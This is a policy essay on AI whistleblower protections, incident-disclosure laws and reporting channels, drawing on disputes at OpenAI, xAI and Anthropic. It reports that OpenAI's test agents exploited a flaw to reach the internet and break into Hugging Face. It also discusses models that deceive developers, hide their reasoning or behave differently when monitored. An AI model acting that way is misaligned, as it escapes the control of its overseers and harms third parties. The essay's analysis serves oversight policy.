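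California looks weakest on the second condition. Its emergency services office has no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors. New York's new office could do better, depending on whom it hires. Illinois's annual auditors may learn of an incident long after it happened. The EU AI Office, with its investigative powers, comes closest to meeting the condition, as long as its small staff doesn't have to handle many incidents at once.

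The state laws mostly meet the third, because their lists are short and their fines are modest, but the open-ended duty in S. 5601 does not. As Takáts's model predicts, though, modest fines may give companies little reason to look for incidents. One solution may be a personal fine, as in Part 21, for directors who knowingly stay silent, which can deter concealment without punishing honest mistakes.

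None of the three conditions deals with the problem the hospitals had. The one kind of incident in SB 53 that could give early warning involves a model deceiving its developer, and a company is likely to miss it when the deception works. The first sign may be a few strange transcripts, and the company's duty to report won't begin until somebody takes them seriously.

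## What has happened inside AI companies

In the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, so this case is better documented than most, but the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols rests on the employees' word. OpenAI told the Times that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

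Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May an internal OpenAI team had noticed that models under test were using a software flaw to reach the open internet. OpenAI concedes in its own report on the attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

If OpenAI had treated the May escape as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, about a month before the attack. But nobody was hurt in May, so the escape would have counted only under the rule on models that deceive their developer. OpenAI could have argued that its models had merely exploited a bug during a hacking test. A 60-day deadline, like the one for nuclear suppliers, would have fallen on 25 July, after the attack was over.

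A hotline to the same executives would have added nothing, because they had already read the warning. SB 53's internal process might have done more, because its quarterly reports go to the directors, who could have overruled the executives. The two employees would probably have needed to report to someone outside the company who could demand the test logs. The EU AI Office gained that power only in August.

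The employees seem to have asked for the right thing. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). That result slightly overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

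Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in spring 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave his own version in an interview, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says the human resources department then gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

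The company's main official reason for firing him was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But according to Mowshowitz's post, he says the company told him that it fired him rather than giving him a warning because of the security memo. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of this, but it is one man's account and no court has tested it.

OpenAI could have had both reasons for firing him. By Aschenbrenner's account, the document was the offence, but the memo was why he was fired rather than given a lesser penalty. Under the test in Grassley's federal bill, that would be enough for him to make his case, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for the document alone. His memo also fits the bill's low bar for security lapses almost exactly. An open channel would have made little difference, because he had already reached the board,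 the most senior audience in the company, and needed protection for having done so.

### A launch dispute and a lawsuit

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a product launch. The timing doesn't show that the objection led to the dismissal, since executives often argue about launches. A disclosure duty would help in such a dispute if the company had skipped a pre-launch review that its published framework required. Whistleblower laws are unlikely to cover a dispute over whether the product is a good idea.

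In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX. According to iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), he claims that xAI fired him for repeatedly warning its leaders about its chatbot, Grok, and pushing for stronger safeguards. His reported concerns include misinformation, bias, security vulnerabilities, dangerous outputs and whether the existing safeguards were good enough. He was due to discuss some of them internally when his employment ended. He has not proved his claims in court, and xAI had not publicly answered them in detail when the article was published.

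Some of the warnings on Kim's list are easier to tie to a law than others. An engineer would often struggle to name the law a chatbot breaks by giving biased or false answers. Naming one is easier for a security vulnerability, particularly if the company has published a promise about how it protects its systems. If Kim's lawyers can tie even one of his warnings to a rule, section 1102.5 could cover that warning, and xAI would have to explain the timing. The suit may also force xAI to hand over internal emails, which a hotline run by the company would not do.

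### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute grew out of an argument about how models reason. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that the industry should preserve this ability to check. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2026, Balesni, Korbak and Wang raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

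Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it to Greenblatt, with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

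Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

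On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

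OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Its 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". In that statement, OpenAI also said that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and generally keeps employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

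The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Each describes a different spoken reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, with no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
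- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any intellectual property. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

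Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three deny being the source for The Information. Greenblatt also denies it.

No court has tested either account, and each has a weak point. OpenAI says that it found something worse than the researchers admit, but it hasn't said what. It may have good reasons, since explaining how someone mishandled a secret can give the secret away, but outsiders can't check the claim. The researchers can't use the disappearing messages to clear themselves, because the messages no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says that the use of Signal, which it hadn't approved, wasn't the only reason for the firings.

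In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing it. Koch runs AIWI, so he is hardly neutral. Their charge holds only if the researchers shared no more than the promise covered, which OpenAI disputes.

### What might have changed the outcome

Between them, the three had taken their concerns to the chief scientist, a senior executive and a board member, so another internal channel would have added little.

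SB 53 doesn't specifically require a company to announce that a new design makes a model harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed this about Astra in its safety documents, according to Koch, and it could do so without publishing the design. If a law required every developer to report how readable its models' reasoning is, safety researchers might have less need to persuade their bosses in private.

The law protects the three researchers' internal warnings better than their talks with evaluators. Neither section 1102.5 nor Grassley's bill covers reports to outside evaluators such as METR and Greenblatt, so a lawsuit would probably have to rest on what the researchers said inside OpenAI. They would still have to connect those warnings to a broken rule or a danger that the law covers. If they did, the burden of proof would help them a great deal, because OpenAI would have to show a court the evidence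 it has so far kept private.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees are told to share information except in listed categories, such as model architectures. With a list like that, Korbak would have known what he could tell METR, and OpenAI could have cited the rule it thought he had broken.

The three wrote to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October. They asked the company not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping its outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers keep talking to the rest of the field. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the fear that it would cut METR off has not come true. However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access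 falls short of what Altman pledged in September. The damage to morale may be harder to repair. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

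In the letter, the lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers could settle much of the dispute.

The lawmakers had reason to doubt that it would. Casar had written to OpenAI before, and the lawmakers complained that its 31 August reply left out the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. Congress learned of those warnings from the Times. Members of the minority also can't compel an answer by letter. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers.

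### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. OpenAI lists the SEC, the California Attorney General and two federal bodies that handle labour relations and discrimination. Inside the company, employees can report concerns to their manager, human resources, compliance or legal staff instead of the Integrity Line.

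OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy. "Certain issues" may also go to the board's audit committee. An engineer who read this policy after October 2026 might hesitate to report a concern, because OpenAI's security investigators had just searched three safety researchers' phones for leaks. The people who take reports may be different from those who investigate leaks, but OpenAI doesn't state on its policy page that it keeps the two groups separate.

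OpenAI had a worse system before it opened its Integrity Line in April 2024. After the board tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023, an investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

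OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. In late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one, without a scandal forcing it to. Google DeepMind and xAI had not published a policy by mid-2025. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish one.

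Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, suggests why its staff might want to see the terms. After she wrote *Careless People*, a book critical of the company, Meta denounced it and used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. At a public event in London in 2025, she stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. Grassley's bill would ban forced arbitration of disputes brought under it, but it wouldn't cover publishing a book.

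### The case for keeping concerns inside

Companies have a serious argument for internal reporting. People inside can check the logs quickly and stop a test without waiting for an agency to work out whether it has the authority to act. According to Transformer, executives also fear that a company would become unmanageable if staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, partly because its technology matters to national security, though it accepts the legal right to make protected disclosures.

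Secrecy can serve safety. Pachocki said he worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If an employee tried to warn the public by leaking a technique that made a model stronger and harder to monitor, a rival might copy it, which could speed up that race.

A safety concern is hard to separate from company secrets when the design is the danger. Balesni could remove the secrets from a general proposal, but a researcher who wants to show that a particular model is becoming unreadable may have to describe how it works. An outsider who hears only the general version can't tell whether she is right.

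Internal reporting routes also depend on someone reading the reports. OpenAI runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. In September 2026 researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's whole ChatGPT history on a compromised device. DT Next says the report languished until one of them contacted friends at OpenAI and the company's security chief, who responded quickly. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the group $500. An anonymous caller to a hotline would struggle to follow up through personal contacts in this way.

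### Publish your policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (level one) and data on how their systems perform (level two), such as how many people use them and what happens to their reports. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had published even a policy.

The policy is easy to publish because it contains procedures rather than trade secrets, and companies in other industries routinely publish theirs. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he didn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. At the time of Transformer's article, OpenAI hadn't committed to the second level, and it was unclear whether Anthropic would.

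Publishing figures on how a whistleblowing policy is used matters more than publishing the policy. OpenAI's policy looks reasonable on paper, but a policy can look reasonable even if nobody uses it. If a company disclosed that employees had raised 40 safety concerns in a year, leading to 15 changes and two complaints of retaliation, an employee could form some idea of what would happen if she raised one. With only the policy, she has to rely on gossip, which is probably discouraging after the firings at OpenAI.

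There is little solid data on what employees know or believe about their company's reporting system. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders found many who didn't know, understand or trust it. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for reporting a concern, rather than dismissal. AIWI published these remarks without a sample size, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of all staff at one large developer would be far more informative, and any of these companies could run one in a week.

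### Concerns that no rule covers

Some people give up on reporting and either resign or speak publicly while still employed. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Some had resigned, and OpenAI had fired others. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike's broad complaint is hard to frame as a violation, but one part of it involves a number that can be checked. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, and he said the team was "struggling for compute". If SB 53 had existed and OpenAI had put the 20% in its safety framework, Leike could have reported a breach to the Attorney General without arguing about the company's culture. However, a company that expects to be held to a number may leave it out of its framework.

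Fixed disclosure rules are harder to apply to the public warnings of 2026. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development, according to KJZZ. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR published its findings, and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. In October, David Robinson complained that OpenAI works by trial and error.

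These employees were objecting to what the law allows, and none of them needed a secret document to make the point. A hotline operator could do little with "we are moving too fast" except record it, and a regulator couldn't investigate it. Such concerns belong in public debate, so these employees mainly need freedom from non-disparagement clauses like those OpenAI dropped in 2024.

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees doubt that unreleased models can be released safely. Whether a fixed disclosure rule covers this doubt depends on the reason for it. If a company's published framework says that it won't release a model until the model passes a certain test, and employees know that the model failed, they can report a violation once the company releases it. If they simply don't trust the test, they have no violation to report, but a channel for uncertain concerns should still collect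 their doubts. When many people who have worked on a model share these doubts, someone outside the company should at least ask them why.

### The reports that nobody hears about

These cases can't be used to estimate how often raising a concern at an AI company ends badly, because dismissals and lawsuits make the news, while cases where a manager thanks the employee and delays a test do not. If AI companies resemble NAVEX's customers, a large one receives dozens of internal reports a year, but only a handful of disputes across all AI companies have become public since 2024.

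The sample also leaves out failures. An engineer who sees what happened to Korbak and decides to say nothing never appears in a newspaper, nor does one who accepts a settlement with a confidentiality clause.

Cases in which a company acts on concerns raised internally do occasionally become public. According to DT Next, OpenAI said it would not release its newest flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. The public would probably never have known about those concerns if they had led only to another month of testing.

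## How rules and hotlines can be combined

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A disclosure rule that named such escapes would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator within days of discovering it, but no existing rule would require a company to report the engineer's strange transcripts. Disclosure rules and hotlines catch different hazards, so they mostly complement each other, though they compete for investigators' time.

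The thousand invented projects give a rough idea of how much that matters. Of the 20 hazardous projects, the fixed rule alone produced reports on six and the hotline alone on 12. If an official runs both, and the hotline still picks up 60% of the hazards that the rule misses, he receives reports on about 14. If he has time for only 11 investigations, he should spend them all on breaches of the rule, and the hotline adds nothing. With time for 55, he would find about six hazards using either design alone and nine or ten using both, provided he investigates the breaches first.

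### From a listed event to a vague worry

California, New York and the EU each have pieces of a combined scheme. A complete one could work like this:

1. The company must report a short list of events within 72 hours. An engineer should be able to recognise each one without judging how dangerous it is. A model reaching a network that the company had closed to it would qualify.
2. The company must also report a serious danger that isn't on the list, but only once a named senior officer has concluded that the danger is substantial and specific. The officer risks a fine for knowingly hiding it, not for misjudging it. Employees may report such dangers themselves, and the law protects them if they do.
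3. An advice line takes the uncertain cases. Its experts tell the caller what would make her observation more or less worrying, and pass nothing on without her consent.
4. When similar vague reports keep arriving, the agency finds out whether they describe a real event and, if so, adds it to the list.

The catch-all category needs the most care, because Takáts's model predicts a very large number of defensive reports when a duty to report is vague and the fines are heavy. There should be fewer if the duty applies only once a single officer has reached a conclusion about the concern. But that officer then has a reason never to reach one, so employees need their own right to report.

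Bullock and Arnold commented on a draft report that seemed to protect whistleblowers who raised lawful dangers only if the company had violated its own policies. A company with weak policies would then face fewer protected reports, so they recommended that lawmakers use a test based on how serious and how likely the danger is.

The last step could start when the engineer and two people at other companies report, some months apart, that a model behaves differently when it seems to notice monitoring. The agency asks every developer about this, which also helps to hide who called. If several find the behaviour in their logs, the agency can add to the list an event that engineers will recognise, such as a model that passes a safety test when told that people are watching and fails the same test when told that they aren't.

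The agency should also remove items from the disclosure list. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since 1972, and the agency could avoid this problem if items expired after five years unless it renewed them. A good advice line deletes its conversations, which limits what the agency can learn from them, but with the caller's permission, staff could send the agency's analysts a one-line description of the concern.

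### How European aviation does it

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and protection for people who report. It has applied since November 2015.

Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and some others must report certain occurrences that may pose a significant risk, from structural defects to crew incapacitation. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The detailed list of occurrences is in a separate regulation, according to *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, a guidance page from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The European Commission adopts that list, so it can change an item without amending the main law. It must also keep a simplified list for simpler aircraft. AI lawmakers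 could do the same for small developers.

Every organisation must also run a system for voluntary reports of anything the reporter perceives "as an actual or potential hazard to aviation safety". The organisation has to pass on any such report that may involve a real risk, even if the employee who made it was unsure.

The protection rests on "just culture", the principle that people are not punished for honest actions in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence and wilful violations can still be punished. An employer may not penalise a worker for what she reported unless she committed wilful misconduct or severely disregarded an obvious risk. Each country must name a body to hear complaints about breaches of this protection.

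The European Parliament and Council set no minimum number of deaths in their aviation reporting rules and did not require the reporter to identify a broken rule. As worded, the rules give a mechanic who reports an odd vibration the same protection as a captain who reports a near collision. Most of the laws an AI tester could use give her much less protection for reporting a pattern in test transcripts. If she worked on aircraft, those transcripts would probably be enough to protect her. Unease alone might not be, since she would still have to supply some safety-related information.

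The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) counts just over 200,000 reports in the EU's central database for 2015 and 291,458 for 2019. Growing air traffic would have produced some of the increase, but a staff evaluation by the European Commission (2021) found that the rise went well beyond the expected trend. The accident rate also fell, from 3.5 per million flights to 1.3, but it had been falling since 2014, before the law applied. The Commission concedes that it can't separate the effect of reporting from other causes of safer flying.

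In the best precedent for a combined scheme, no one can tell how much the mandatory and voluntary parts each contribute, because many national authorities encourage organisations to send in everything and don't record which reports were mandatory. This is convenient for reporters, who don't have to classify what they saw.

An AI version would probably have the same weak points. By 2020 the European Commission had identified 11 countries that had failed to name a just-culture body, so workers there had a legal right but nobody to enforce it. In small organisations, colleagues could often work out from the circumstances who had reported, a problem the engineer's five-person team shares. Some authorities spent so much effort collecting and processing reports that they had little time left to analyse them. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives told the European Commission that it was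 unclear what happened to reports once an authority had them.

Just culture would also be harder to apply at a frontier developer than at most airlines. When a mechanic reports a crack, the airline usually wants to know about it, but an AI engineer may be reporting a decision that her managers made on purpose.

### Who should receive the reports

The table compares six possible recipients. The ratings are judgements, and the skill ratings for the American public bodies are especially uncertain.

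| Recipient | Independence from the company | Technical skill | Secrecy | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Weak | Can call on the company's own experts | Strong for company secrets, weaker for the reporter's name | Can stop a test or a launch the same day |
| California Attorney General | Strong | Mainly legal | Must consider trade secrets before sharing; no promise of anonymity | Can sue over a breach; no clear mandate for lawful dangers |
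| California Office of Emergency Services | Strong | Unproven on AI | Receives incident reports in confidence | No clear power to change a company's behaviour |
| EU AI Office | Strong | A 36-person evaluation unit | Secure inbox; asks consent before identifying a reporter to others | Can demand documents and evaluate models under the AI Act |
| Federal body | Strong, but priorities shift with each administration | Depends on the agency | Potentially strong | No established authority over catastrophic AI risk |
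| Independent non-profit | Fairly strong, though the company controls its access | High | Depends on its own security | Can publish, sometimes with redactions |

No recipient scores well on everything, which is a reason to divide the work among them. A non-profit could give advice, a board could act on urgent problems inside the company, and a public agency could take mandatory reports and serious concerns that the board ignored.

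California has a less sensible arrangement, in which incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and employees' warnings to the state about dangers go to the Attorney General. Unless the two offices compare files, neither will notice when an employee describes an incident that her company never reported. European aviation avoids this problem by storing both kinds of report together.

The Institute for Law & AI suggested that federal reports go to whichever agency already gathers sensitive information from frontier developers. At the time, that was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, under reporting requirements from the Biden administration. The institute also notes that companies would worry less about their secrets if the law protected only reports made through the official channel. That limit seems unwise, because most people complain to a manager first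 and would not be protected when they did.

METR has more relevant skill than most public bodies, but a small organisation that attackers have reason to target will find it hard to keep secrets. In 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A non-profit that held the names of worried employees would be an even more attractive target.

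### Answering the person who reported

The confusion of the 23 industry representatives suggests that collecting reports is easier than answering them. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures to follow deadlines like those in the EU Whistleblower Directive, which requires acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

In aviation, an organisation that identifies a risk must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, its final results within three months. Many companies complained that 30 days was too short, though the Commission found no evidence that they generally missed the deadline. An AI agency could likewise give the reporter a preliminary answer within 30 days. None of these deadlines is short enough to help with the tester's warning about Monday's sandbox test, so somebody has to read new reports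 every day to pick out the urgent ones.

Ganz and Koch also recommend that agencies:

- have AI experts on staff or within easy reach;
- keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and accept anonymous reports;
- use independent fact-finders, who work to deadlines and hear from the whistleblower;
- publish anonymised figures on how many cases they received, how these ended and how long they took.

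Publishing the figures may matter most, because without them a missed deadline is visible only to the person who is waiting.

### Rules about what employees may share

A rule can also specify what employees may disclose and to whom. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff get company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

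If a fixed rule gives a short list of confidential subjects, an employee can talk freely about anything else without asking a lawyer first. An ordinary confidentiality agreement makes everything secret unless the company says otherwise.

Excluding architectures, though, limits what employees can explain about some safety concerns. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn were worried about new designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An Anthropic engineer with the same worry could presumably show METR that the reasoning had become unreadable, but she couldn't explain the design that caused it. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic excludes this information because it has a high risk of leaking.

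Publication raises a similar difficulty. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that researchers had feared companies would steer reviews by controlling what evaluators could see and publish. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

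METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still have to take METR's word for much of the evidence behind its conclusions. Relying on METR is better than relying on the company, but a regulator with the same access could act on the evidence.

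OpenAI has moved more cautiously. METR and Redwood Research took part in a first pilot there, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, a six-week project on site. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure its trainers use to score it). The team may do excellent research, but employees can't bring concerns to it after the project ends.

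These are all agreements between organisations, and it isn't clear that they give employees any rights. A statute could use the same kind of list to give employees rights.

### The immunity in trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives civil and criminal immunity to an employee who shares a trade secret in confidence with an attorney or an official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee may reach the official "either directly or indirectly", according to the text quoted by the Institute for Law & AI.

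How much this helps depends on which part of the combined scheme she is using:

- If she suspects that her company has hidden a listed event, she suspects a violation and can send the state the evidence, including architectures.
- If the danger isn't on the list, the immunity covers her only if the law requires the company to report that danger and she suspects that it hasn't.
- If she wants advice about odd transcripts, she doesn't suspect a violation yet. She probably can't show them even to an attorney under this immunity.
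- If she writes to METR or the EU AI Office, she isn't writing to an American official or to an attorney. She could argue that she is reaching an official "indirectly", but that would be a risky thing to rely on.

The gap for the AI Office is unfortunate because the office has better investigative powers than any American recipient. Congress could close most of these gaps by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. A state can't amend the federal act, but each reporting duty it adds lets employees safely disclose more.

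### Money, narrowing and excuses

Someone has to pay the investigators. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would cover incident investigations and much else. But private funders can lose interest, and a hotline needs to operate for decades. Fees negotiated with each company would undermine the independence that Anthropic says evaluators need. Fines are also a poor source of funding because they depend on finding violations, and investigating a vague concern usually doesn't uncover one.

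A levy on large developers, at a rate set by statute, looks like the least bad option. But a 0.1% levy would raise only $500,000 from a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's heavier duties begin. That is less than the median yearly pay Ganz and Koch give for an Anthropic engineer. The biggest companies would have to supply most of the money, and the agency would still struggle to hire people those companies want.

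A list might also discourage people from reporting concerns that aren't on it. An employee who doesn't find her worry there may conclude that the worry doesn't matter. In the invented example, the combined scheme found 14 hazards because the open channel still picked up 60% of those the rule had missed. If the list reduced that share to below about 43%, the official would hear about fewer hazards than with an open channel alone. Nobody has measured this effect at AI companies. A single form for every kind of report, like the pooled systems in aviation, should reduce it, as long as the agency sorts the reports and records which kind each one was.

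The opposite worry is that a legislature will set up a hotline and consider the job done. Bullock and Arnold recommend whistleblower protections partly as "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions", which makes them attractive to lawmakers who want to avoid imposing duties. Voluntary evaluation can also serve as an excuse. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access.

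In California, however, starting with uncontroversial whistleblower protections may have made it possible to pass disclosure duties too. The Institute for Law & AI described an early version of SB 53 as a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and noted that some prominent opponents of the vetoed SB 1047 approved of it. By the time the governor signed SB 53, it also contained the disclosure duties. One bill isn't enough to establish that this is the usual pattern.

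Lawmakers could make the excuse harder to use by requiring the hotline's office to publish an anonymized yearly report on the dangers it heard about but had no power to act on. The report would in effect list the duties that the legislature had not yet passed into law.
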